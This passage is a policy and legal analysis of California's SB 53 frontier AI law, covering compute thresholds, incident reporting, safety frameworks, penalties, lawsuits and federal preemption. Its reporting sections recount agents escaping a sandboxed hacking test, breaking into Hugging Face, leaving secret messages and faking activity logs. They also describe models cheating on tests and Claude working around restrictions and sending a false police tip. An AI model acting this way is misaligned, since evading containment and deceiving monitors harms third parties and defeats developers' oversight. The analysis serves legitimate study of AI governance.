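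The concern about startups is stronger. OpenAI raised it in a 2025 letter to Newsom, writing, "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot" (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). But a lower compute threshold need not burden startups if the expensive duties still apply only to companies with high revenue or spending.

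California will soon have an occasion to reconsider its definitions, as the Department of Technology's first recommendations on them are due by 1 January 2027. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice (Ziosi, 2026), lists which companies to cover among the early choices that will shape how the state manages AI risk. The act directs the department to prefer definitions that are simple, that a developer can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. A definition based on compute is simple and can be applied before training, but it is hard for outsiders to verify, as the surprise over Claude showed. The department must also follow any federal definition that is consistent with the act's purposes.

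Even a good recommendation made at the start of 2027 would not take effect until January 2028 if legislators followed the calendar of SB 53, which was signed in September and took effect in January. By then, at the sixfold annual rate, the compute needed for a given capability would have fallen by another five-sixths.

A capability threshold would avoid this erosion because the law would cover any model that could, for example, carry out a serious cyberattack by itself, whatever its training compute. Large developers already use such thresholds in their frameworks. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 that its Astra model had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks, and that the company paused some internal work on the model until stronger security was in place.

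Capability is harder to use as a test of who the law covers. A developer learns what a model can do only after much of its training, and a small company would have to pay for tests to find out whether it had any duties. A company that tested carelessly might miss a capability and wrongly conclude that it had no duties. Pretraining loss could serve as a compromise, since Kaplan says researchers can use it to forecast how capable a model will be. But developers measure it before reinforcement learning, so a threshold based on loss would miss abilities gained at that stage.

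A simpler way to close the gap that Kaplan's disclosure exposed is to attach duties to companies rather than to individual models. Once a company had trained one model above the compute threshold, it would have to report serious incidents involving any of its foundation models. SB 53's whistleblower chapter already works this way. The rest of the bill came closer to this approach before September 2025, when amendments excluded foundation models below the threshold, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

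Applying every duty to every model would be wasteful, because a large developer may release dozens of small models that pose no serious danger. But requiring large developers to report incidents involving any of their models would add little work, since a harmless model produces no incidents to report. It would also cover most of the 2026 Claude models that SB 53's reporting duty now leaves out. It would not cover a newcomer that trained a dangerous model with 10^25 operations and had never trained a larger one. To cover that company, legislators would need a lower compute threshold or a capability test.

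## What companies need not report

SB 53 requires developers to report only a narrow set of events, so the state may not be told when something goes wrong, even if the law covers the developer and its model. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into another company's systems. A state official later said that the law had not required OpenAI to report the incident.

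### The reporting duties in SB 53

The California Legislature's act defines a "critical safety incident" as any of four events:

1. Weight theft: someone accesses, alters or copies a frontier model's weights without permission, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
2. Catastrophic harm: a catastrophic risk comes true. This means that a single incident contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.
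3. Loss of control: the developer loses control of a frontier model, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
4. Deception: a frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside a test designed to elicit such behavior, and only if it shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Only the deception category covers events that have not yet harmed anyone. Arnold and Llerena (2026) note in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that New York and Illinois define reportable incidents identically, so their laws will have the same gaps.

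| What the developer sends | Who must send it | Deadline | Recipient | What the act gives the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report of a critical safety incident | Every frontier developer | 15 days after discovery | Cal OES | No access to the report |
| Warning that such an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Every frontier developer | 24 hours after discovery | A suitable authority, such as the police | No right to a notice |
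| Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Cal OES | No access to the summary |

An incident report must also state whether the event involved internal use. A developer that later learns more may amend its report but doesn't have to. Members of the public can also report incidents through Cal OES's online portal, so a company that suffers an attack could report it there. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. Each year from 2027, it must give the Legislature and the governor an anonymized summary of the incidents it has reviewed.

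The summaries of internal use matter because a developer's strongest models usually run inside the company first, sometimes with fewer safeguards than the public versions. But the act requires a developer to summarize only "any assessment" it makes, and sets no minimum for how often or how thoroughly it must assess. Arnold and Llerena warn that such a rule rewards companies for skipping assessments or doing them badly. SB 53 limits the problem somewhat, since a large developer must follow its own safety framework, which must describe how it assesses internal risks. The act also doesn't define internal use, so it is unclear whether a safety test counts.

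Cal OES and the attorney general may pass incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government. The clause that allows this does not mention summaries of internal use. Arnold and Llerena find such limits confusing because these summaries are among the most likely sources of information about national security.

### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI (2026) explained that it had been testing how well its models could hack, with the filters that normally block cyberattacks switched off. The test environment had no direct internet access. The models got out, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

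About 700 agents joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, as Sabin reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. The company did not learn that OpenAI was responsible until the following week, according to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*.

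When OpenAI knew is less clear. The company wrote that its security team had discovered the activity, but gave no date. Reuters' sources, cited in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), said the company noticed only after someone had notified the FBI. OpenAI's later technical report, which Sabin summarizes, describes earlier signs. In May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and others reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about the message board, and the staff on call decided not to stop the test. OpenAI conceded that "with the benefit of hindsight" some of these signals could have led it to respond sooner.

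OpenAI let the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigate the agents' behavior. Mission Local reports that the company limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and that they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how it had responded. CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI, blaming the breach on a lack of safeguards.

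### Whether OpenAI had to report it

As Anthropic's Sam McCandlish has suggested, the reporting duty may not have covered the incident at all, because the models involved may not have exceeded the compute threshold. But suppose at least one of them did.

The weight-theft category doesn't apply because nobody was hurt. It wouldn't apply even if the agents had copied a frontier model's weights in addition to the credentials and code they took.

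The agents' conduct fits the catastrophic-harm category, but the damage was too small. They carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. No one was killed or injured, however, and Arnold and Llerena describe the monetary harm as limited.

The loss-of-control category comes closest to describing the incident. The act doesn't define the term, but its ordinary meaning seems to cover hundreds of agents leaving a closed test and attacking a third party. Again, nobody was hurt, so OpenAI had no duty to report under this category.

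That leaves deception, which has three conditions:

- *The model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring.* When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had hidden what they were doing. METR's report in late August found that they had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. This condition now looks satisfied.
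- *It happened outside a test designed to elicit this behavior.* OpenAI was testing whether its models could find and exploit security flaws. It was not testing whether they would falsify logs or attack a real company, so this condition is probably satisfied too.
- *It showed materially increased catastrophic risk.* Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest condition to meet, because a break-in with limited damage is a long way from 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. They add that most improvements in a model's abilities also raise the risk. On the other side, a test score shows only what a model can do, while this incident showed that the developer's controls had failed to contain it.

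A report was therefore arguably due, and the case for one is stronger now than it was in July, but OpenAI could reasonably have concluded that none was required. The July 2025 text of the bill, which lacked the third condition, would have made the answer clear.

The state took the opposite view. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. METR published its findings on the faked logs about two weeks later.

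If a report was due, its deadline is also uncertain. The developer has 15 days from when it discovers the incident, but the act doesn't define discovery. An incident can count as deception without an outside victim, so OpenAI might have discovered one as early as the alert of 27 June, making the report due on 12 July. If OpenAI discovered the incident only when it traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own models, which it had done by 21 July, the deadline could have been as late as 5 August. A company that watches its models less closely discovers incidents later, so its reports are due later.

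The state would also have learned little from a report. OpenAI's first public statement already contained more than the date, reason and brief description that the act requires. A report need not answer the questions about safeguards and the company's response that METR and Redwood agreed not to examine.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reached the same conclusion as Cal OES but misdescribed the act in two ways. It said developers must report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, omitting the deception category. It also said the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The act's only exception for evaluations is in the deception category, and it covers only tests designed to produce the deception. If a model caused an injury after escaping from a hacking test, the developer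 would have to report it.

### Staff warnings and whistleblower protection

*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (The New York Times, 2026) reports that two OpenAI employees emailed top executives months before the breach, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time, and the employees said no new security measures followed. Marcus (2026) reproduces that passage in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* and argues that the board should replace the company's management. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri responded that the company takes every safety concern seriously and has internal channels for raising them, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Times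 article.

SB 53 protects employees who give such warnings if their jobs include dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. They can go to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague whose job also includes this work and who has authority to investigate or fix the problem. They must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the act.

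An email about weak monitoring might not meet the first test, because the employee would need grounds to expect catastrophic harm. The second test may be easier to meet. If the company's safety framework promised to monitor models during testing and the company wasn't doing so, the employee would be reporting a violation of the act. The act doesn't list journalists among the protected recipients, so an employee who went to the *Times* could not rely on this chapter for protection.

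Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reports. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation, and share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least quarterly, except those a report accuses. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

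These rules protect the employee but do not require executives to act on the warning. The quarterly report to directors could still have made a difference at OpenAI, because it would have informed people other than the executives trying to meet the release date of a qualifying complaint.

### Anthropic's disclosure and other companies' silence

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

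In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable" (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*, 2026).

SB 53 almost certainly didn't require Anthropic to report the false tip. Nobody was hurt, and a spam message to the police is not evidence of increased catastrophic risk. Haiku is Anthropic's line of small models, so this model may fall below the compute threshold. Even if the incident had been reportable, taking two months to notice it would not in itself have broken the 15-day rule.

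Hugging Face had already announced an attack when OpenAI came forward about the breach, so people were looking for the culprit. The false tip, by contrast, was in a Philadelphia police spam folder. Anthropic was slow to disclose it, but without that disclosure the police might never have learned where the tip came from.

In July, KQED wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed containment failures. Meta disclosed a similar incident within weeks, and Google has also disclosed one, according to the Chinese summary of the *Times* article. Mission Local also cites a Reuters report linking OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May in which agents hijacked a German website.

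A company that has disclosed nothing may have had no incident, failed to notice one, or kept one secret. Suppose ten companies run similar tests, eight have had an incident, and half of those eight disclose it. Four of the six silent companies have then had an incident, so silence lowers the chance that a company has had one only from 80% to 67%.

The share of incidents that companies disclose is unknown, but the timing of the known cases suggests that a company's silence is weak evidence that its models are safe. In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed break-ins that had happened during testing. It seems more likely that the attack prompted companies to check their records, or to publish what they already knew, than that their models all began to misbehave that summer.

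Most of these events fall outside the reporting duty, so a company's silence doesn't show that it broke the law. The company could also have filed a confidential report. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The state's first yearly summary may show whether Cal OES has received any reports. If it has received none, that could mean that there were no incidents, that none met the definition, or that developers failed to report them.

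A count of public disclosures doesn't show which company is safest. According to the Chinese summary, OpenAI has had the most incidents of concerning behavior, but it has also faced unusually close investigation. Arnold and Llerena point out that under a mostly voluntary system, companies that share information attract more scrutiny than those that don't.

### OpenAI's request to extend the law

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI's global affairs team called for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation, to catch any that hack into other systems or read confidential data. It also wanted stricter cybersecurity rules throughout development, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez.

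OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53 reversed its position from a year earlier, when it lobbied against the bill, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The new position was consistent with what the company had just learned, but it was also convenient. OpenAI was under investigation in several states and had already begun paying for the kind of safeguards it wanted the law to require of others. It said those safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

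Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such requirements could create a "moat" around established companies. Newer developers would have to pay for more staff, monitoring technology and internal reviews. Kimura said the protections might still be necessary.

The moat argument has some force against mandatory monitoring and security, which need engineers and computing power. It is much weaker against a duty to report, because a short statement about an incident the company already knows of takes little effort. California could also spare startups by limiting the new requirements to large frontier developers.

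Monitoring and reporting requirements are also less effective without each other. If the law had required monitoring but kept the current definition of a critical safety incident, OpenAI might have caught its agents sooner and still had no clear duty to tell anyone outside the company. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, whose lead writer is Scott Singer, likewise concludes that California will need to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

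### The case for narrow reporting

A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. Models often misbehave in small ways. METR found that they "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests, and in one case a model that was supposed to update a web app produced a screenshot of a fake version instead. Requiring companies to report every such case could make the serious ones harder to find.

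Early reports could also create a security risk, because they might describe flaws that nobody has fixed yet, and a state database of such flaws would attract hackers. The Legislature found that publishing incident reports could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. These risks justify keeping reports confidential and brief, as SB 53 does, but they are a weak reason not to collect them.

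The most serious objection is that wider reporting could discourage testing. OpenAI switched off its models' safeguards to find out the worst the models could do. If companies had to report every alarming result of such tests to a regulator, they might run gentler or fewer tests, and dangerous abilities would then come to light only after release. To reduce this risk, Arnold and Llerena suggest minimum requirements for testing, so that companies can't avoid reports by not looking for problems, and they would let developers combine and anonymize some reports. For urgent cases, they propose a simple notice first and a fuller report once the company has dealt with the problem.

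They would also base the duty to report on how much the government could learn about risk from an event, for example because it was unexpected or revealed a security failure. That standard would have covered the Hugging Face breach, but developers would still have to judge the importance of their own incidents. A rule that required a report whenever a model gained unauthorized access to a computer system outside the company would be narrower and easier to apply. Developers could then test as aggressively as they liked without filing reports, as long as the model stayed inside the company's systems. The rule would not cover Claude's false tip, because it went through a public web form, so the state would still learn of similar incidents only if developers included them in their periodic summaries.

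## What happens when a company breaks its own safety policy

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to follow their own safety frameworks, so a developer that violates its framework also breaks the law. How much this protects the public depends first on what the developer chose to put in the framework.

### How a company's policy becomes a legal duty

A developer can satisfy the act with a framework that commits it to very little. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in September 2025 that developers only had to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risk. For example, the framework must cover the use of outside assessors, but a developer that never uses them can apparently comply by saying so.

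The developer must review its framework at least once a year and may change it at any time. It must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. No official has to approve the change, and the act sets no standard for judging the justification.

Suppose a company has promised six weeks of outside testing before any major release, but wants to launch a model on 1 March without the tests. Launching while the promise is still in its framework would be illegal. But if the company removes the promise on 28 February, it can apparently launch the next day and wait until 30 March to publish the new text and its reasons for the change. The act bans misleading statements about complying with the framework, so the company would have to be careful about what it said in the meantime. Even so, the published policy might be out of date for a month.

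Developers may also redact parts of a published framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they redacted and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The attorney general could therefore enforce a clause the public has never seen.

This approach has advantages. Legislators would have struggled to write detailed rules for models that did not exist yet, and a developer can improve its safeguards without waiting for a new statute. The act also gave legal force to policies that companies had mostly been free to ignore.

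### The incentive to promise little

Under SB 53, a specific promise is riskier for a company than a vague one. Suppose one developer writes that it will not release a model until an outside laboratory has confirmed that the safeguards work, while another with an equally capable model writes that it will apply whatever safeguards it considers appropriate. If both release their models after only the same internal tests, the first has broken the law and the second has not, so the first company's lawyers will probably recommend vaguer wording next time.

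The Midas Project, which tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, makes a similar complaint in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. It argues that developers judge their own work by standards they wrote themselves, and that those standards are largely inadequate.

Some pressures discourage vague safety policies. Business customers may want to know exactly what a developer tests for, and a company that weakens a strict framework has to explain the change publicly, although this second pressure doesn't affect companies that never made strict promises. New York's requirement for more detailed frameworks may also make it harder to keep policies vague from January 2027.

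### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation that a company had broken SB 53 in this way came about six weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, OpenAI's safety report on the model, describes it as the first launch the company treated as "High capability" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said it was "activating the associated safeguards" although it lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

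Nolan (2026) explains in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI's framework requires special protections meant to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said it found no sign that OpenAI had put these protections in place before the release.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra protections were necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. The company believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. It also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the model's safety report.

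Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, which sponsored SB 53, disagreed. "It doesn't look ambiguous to me," he wrote. The Midas Project argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

To win a case, the attorney general would probably have to prove three things:

1. OpenAI used more than 10^26 operations to train the model. If it used fewer, it is unsettled whether the penalty clause would apply.
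2. The framework required the protections, either because high cybersecurity risk was enough or because the model also had long-range autonomy.
3. OpenAI released the model without them.

The hardest point to prove would be that GPT-5.3-Codex met the framework's definition of long-range autonomy. OpenAI admits that it has no definitive way to measure this and relies on substitute tests and the judgment of its own experts. The Midas Project points out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. That is a reason to doubt OpenAI's conclusion about GPT-5.3-Codex, but it doesn't prove that the model met the definition.

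If OpenAI's safety report only clarified the framework, the company had no new duty. But if the report added a condition, it changed the framework, and a material change requires OpenAI to publish a new version and a justification.

SB 53 doesn't tell judges how to read an unclear safety framework. In contract cases, courts often interpret an ambiguous clause against the party that wrote it. A similar rule for these frameworks would remove much of the advantage of vague drafting.

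In February, California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. It has since announced no action over GPT-5.3-Codex. Bonta sued OpenAI in November, but over the Hugging Face breach and other failures during testing.

### What a violation costs

Only the attorney general can seek a fine under SB 53. A customer, a rival or a watchdog such as the Midas Project can complain to that office but can't sue for the penalty. Employees, however, can sue a developer that retaliates against them for protected whistleblowing, as Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* explains.

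The fine can reach $1 million per violation. The act's exception for honest, reasonable misstatements doesn't cover a failure to follow the framework. If OpenAI honestly and reasonably misread its own policy, it would have a defense against the charge of misleading the public but not against the charge of skipping required safeguards. A court could still set a lower fine for an honest mistake.

For the largest developers, $1 million is a tiny amount. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). That quarter had 92 days, or 132,480 minutes:

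$17 billion / 132,480 = about $128,000 a minute

$1 million / $128,000 = about 8 minutes

For a developer with just over $500 million in yearly revenue, the same fine is about 17 hours of revenue.

A company tempted to skip a test would also compare the fine with the cost of waiting. Suppose a new model would bring in an extra $10 million a day and the promised tests take two weeks. Running the tests would delay $140 million in sales, while the fine for skipping them would be at most $1 million if the attorney general could prove only one violation.

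The act has no rule for counting violations. If a company ran a model without a required safeguard for 90 days, a court might count one violation or 90, so the maximum penalty could be $1 million or $90 million. Even the higher figure is about half a day of Anthropic's revenue. Unlike New York, California has no higher maximum for repeat offenders, although a judge might see a second breach as evidence that the conduct was serious.

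A court order could cost a company much more than a fine. SB 53's penalty clause allows only fines, but the attorney general can seek an order under California's general law on business practices. An order that kept a model off the market for a month would cost the company in this example $300 million in delayed sales, and executives who ignored it would risk contempt of court.

Bad publicity can also deter a company, and Steptoe warns developers about losing customers' goodwill. But publicity is a deterrent only if somebody notices the breach. The Midas Project could compare OpenAI's framework with its safety report because both were public. If a company promised to limit which employees could copy a model's weights and then failed to do so, outsiders would have no document to check. Illinois's yearly audits could find some such breaches.

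### Other laws that can make a promise binding

A broken safety promise may also violate laws much older than SB 53. Some of them allow larger payments or let victims sue for themselves.

| Law | Who can sue | What they must prove | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal ban on deceptive practices | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | A statement or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their choices | Showing that consumers cared about the promise |
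| State consumer law | State attorneys general and, in most states, people who lost money | Usually much the same, and private plaintiffs must also show a loss | Courts treat vague praise of one's own product as opinion |
| Securities law | Investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission | In a typical investor fraud suit, a false statement that mattered to investors, made knowingly or recklessly, on which they relied and lost money | Linking a fall in the share price to the falsehood |
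| Contract | The other party to the agreement | A valid agreement, their own performance, a breach and a resulting loss | A policy on a website is rarely a promise to a particular customer |
| Negligence | Anyone the company's carelessness has injured | A duty to take care, a failure to do so, and harm that the failure caused | A broken promise that injures nobody gives nobody a claim |

The FTC's power over deceptive statements seems to cover a company that advertises one safety policy and follows another, but the company could argue that the policy doesn't influence customers. Safety frameworks mostly concern catastrophes, and rules on biological weapons may not affect anyone's decision to subscribe to a chatbot. The commission also can't usually fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It normally has to obtain an order against the company and can seek fines only if the company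 breaks that order. Private citizens can't bring these cases, so the law isn't enforced if the commission chooses not to act.

States have been more active. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, alleging product liability, negligence and deceptive trade practices, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). The Florida Attorney General's Office asks the court to hold Altman personally liable, which might worry an executive more than a fine on the company would.

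PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* reports that Florida's complaint cites both OpenAI's description of safety as "core to our mission" and an advertisement telling parents that ChatGPT had "always-on teen safety protections". The advertisement is easier to challenge because a court can check whether a protection was always on, but would have much more trouble deciding whether safety was core to a company's mission. Consumer law therefore gives companies the same reason to be vague as SB 53 does.

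California's consumer protection law is broader than most. Its Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and a plaintiff can base an "unlawful" claim on the violation of almost any other statute. Private plaintiffs must have lost money or property, and they can get a court order or their money back, but not damages. The attorney general doesn't need to show a loss and can also seek penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. At that rate, 400 violations would match SB 53's maximum penalty for a single violation, and a company that misled millions of customers could owe far more.

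Securities law matters more once a developer sells shares to the public. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic amended the registration statement for its share offering. If a registration statement contains an important falsehood, investors who bought shares in that offering can generally sue the company without proving that it intended to deceive them. Companies protect themselves by warning investors about risks. According to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover. A warning protects a company less if the danger it describes has already happened, because courts have found it misleading to present a past event as a mere possibility.

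Securities law, however, protects investors, whose interests can differ from the public's. If a company skips a promised test, releases its model early and earns more money, its share price may rise. Unless news of the skipped test later lowers the price, investors have no loss to sue over, even if the public was in danger.

The terms that users accept when they sign up can limit their contract claims. In November 2025, criminals attacked Mixpanel, a company that handled data about OpenAI's users, and affected customers sued both companies. OpenAI asked the court to send the claims to individual arbitration, as its terms of use require, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Mixpanel argued that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue. Large customers, such as banks and government agencies, are better placed than ordinary users because they can insist that their contracts include the developer's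 safety promises.

A victim can sue for negligence without having read the framework or relied on it, and can use it as evidence that the company knew about a danger and had identified a way to reduce it. But breaking an internal policy is not automatically negligent, since a company may promise more than reasonable care requires. Since January 2026, developers in California can't escape liability by arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously. The victim must still prove that the developer was careless and that the carelessness caused the harm.

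### The lawsuits of autumn 2026

On 29 September 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit law group, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face breach. LASST sued in its own name, not on behalf of a class. It wants an order barring OpenAI from knowingly causing unauthorized access to computers and from other unfair practices, according to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026).

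LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer-crime statute. Because LASST didn't own the computers that the agents attacked, it sued under the Unfair Competition Law, using the alleged violation as the "unlawful" part of its claim. LASST says it lost resources because it had to divert staff time to the incident. That argument has some support, since California's Supreme Court accepted a similar one from a doctors' association in 2023.

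Proving what OpenAI knew will be harder. The computer-crime statute punishes people who act "knowingly", and nobody has suggested that OpenAI's staff told the agents to attack Hugging Face. LASST alleges that employees or officers knew or were willfully blind. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) notes that the group also relies on the new law against blaming an autonomous AI. That law may stop OpenAI from treating its agents as the culprits, but it is not evidence of what OpenAI's employees knew. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The case appears to be at an early stage.

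On 12 November, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI filed the second suit, also under the Unfair Competition Law, against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. The groups want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, is one of the groups' lawyers. As of 13 November, no court had ruled and no company had filed a response, according to *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

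The four groups rely heavily on what the companies have admitted. Their complaint quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%, and it cites similar warnings from executives at the other companies. The groups argue that no business may knowingly expose the public to such danger. The defendants will probably answer that legislators should decide whether to freeze a whole industry. California judges sometimes decline unfair-competition cases that would require them to set complex economic policy.

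If the suit succeeded because of these warnings, companies would have a reason to stop giving them. SB 53 depends on developers describing their risks honestly, so that would be a loss. But a company shouldn't be able to avoid responsibility for a danger just by admitting to it.

Bonta's suit, filed on 16 November, is the strongest of the three because an attorney general has clear authority to sue. He accuses OpenAI of violating the Unfair Competition Law and creating a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the public's rights. According to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026), he alleges that the company lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He wants damages and an order to stop the dangerous practices. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem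 that every major AI laboratory has identified.

Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that Bonta also accuses OpenAI of deceptive safety claims. The allegation resembles a claim under SB 53, but Barmann describes only the two older grounds. Those have practical advantages for Bonta, because they don't depend on how much compute OpenAI used and they let him seek an order as well as money. He still has to overcome doubts about whether nuisance law, which courts first developed for hazards such as blocked roads and foul smells, covers a software test that went wrong.

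Bonta subpoenaed records from OpenAI before suing. He says the company replied with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). Pennsylvania's attorney general joined a coalition that is also pressing the company for more information about the breach (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). If a court orders OpenAI to hand over its internal records, they may show whether the company followed its own framework during the tests. Bonta would need that evidence to seek a fine under SB 53.

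## How federal law could displace state AI rules

Most of the duties described so far come from state law, which Congress can override with a single sentence of legislation. Of the three state laws on frontier models, only California's SB 53 is in force. Proposals to override such laws have come from Congress, the White House and one developer, Anthropic. They differ greatly in what would replace the state rules.

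### How preemption works

Under the US Constitution, valid federal law prevails over state law. It can displace a state's rule in three ways:

- *Express preemption:* Congress writes a clause that forbids states to regulate a subject. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 has one on airlines' prices, routes and services.
- *Field preemption:* Federal regulation of a subject is so complete that courts conclude Congress left states no room. The radiation safety of nuclear plants is such a field, although the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that California could still block new plants for economic reasons.
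- *Conflict preemption:* A company cannot obey both laws, or the state law obstructs a federal goal. In 2000, the Supreme Court blocked a suit against Honda over a car with no driver's airbag, because federal rules had deliberately let carmakers choose among safety devices.

Field and conflict preemption pose little threat to SB 53 today because Congress has passed no general statute on frontier AI.

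An executive order cannot substitute for a federal statute, because a president carries out statutes but does not make them. According to JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*, President Trump's December 2025 order can remove a state law only after the Commerce Department identifies the law and refers it to the Justice Department, the Justice Department sues, and a court grants an injunction.

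### Floors and ceilings

A federal floor sets a minimum and lets states go further, as the federal minimum wage does. A federal ceiling bars states from going further, and its effect depends on what federal rules, if any, Congress sets. Congress bars states from adding their own safety requirements for high-risk medical devices, but manufacturers still need approval from the Food and Drug Administration. Congress also barred states from regulating airline fares, but it ended federal control of them too.

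A federal ceiling on state AI rules that included federal duties would change who regulates AI developers and how strictly. Without those duties, developers would be left with only general law and their own promises.

### The moratorium and the executive order

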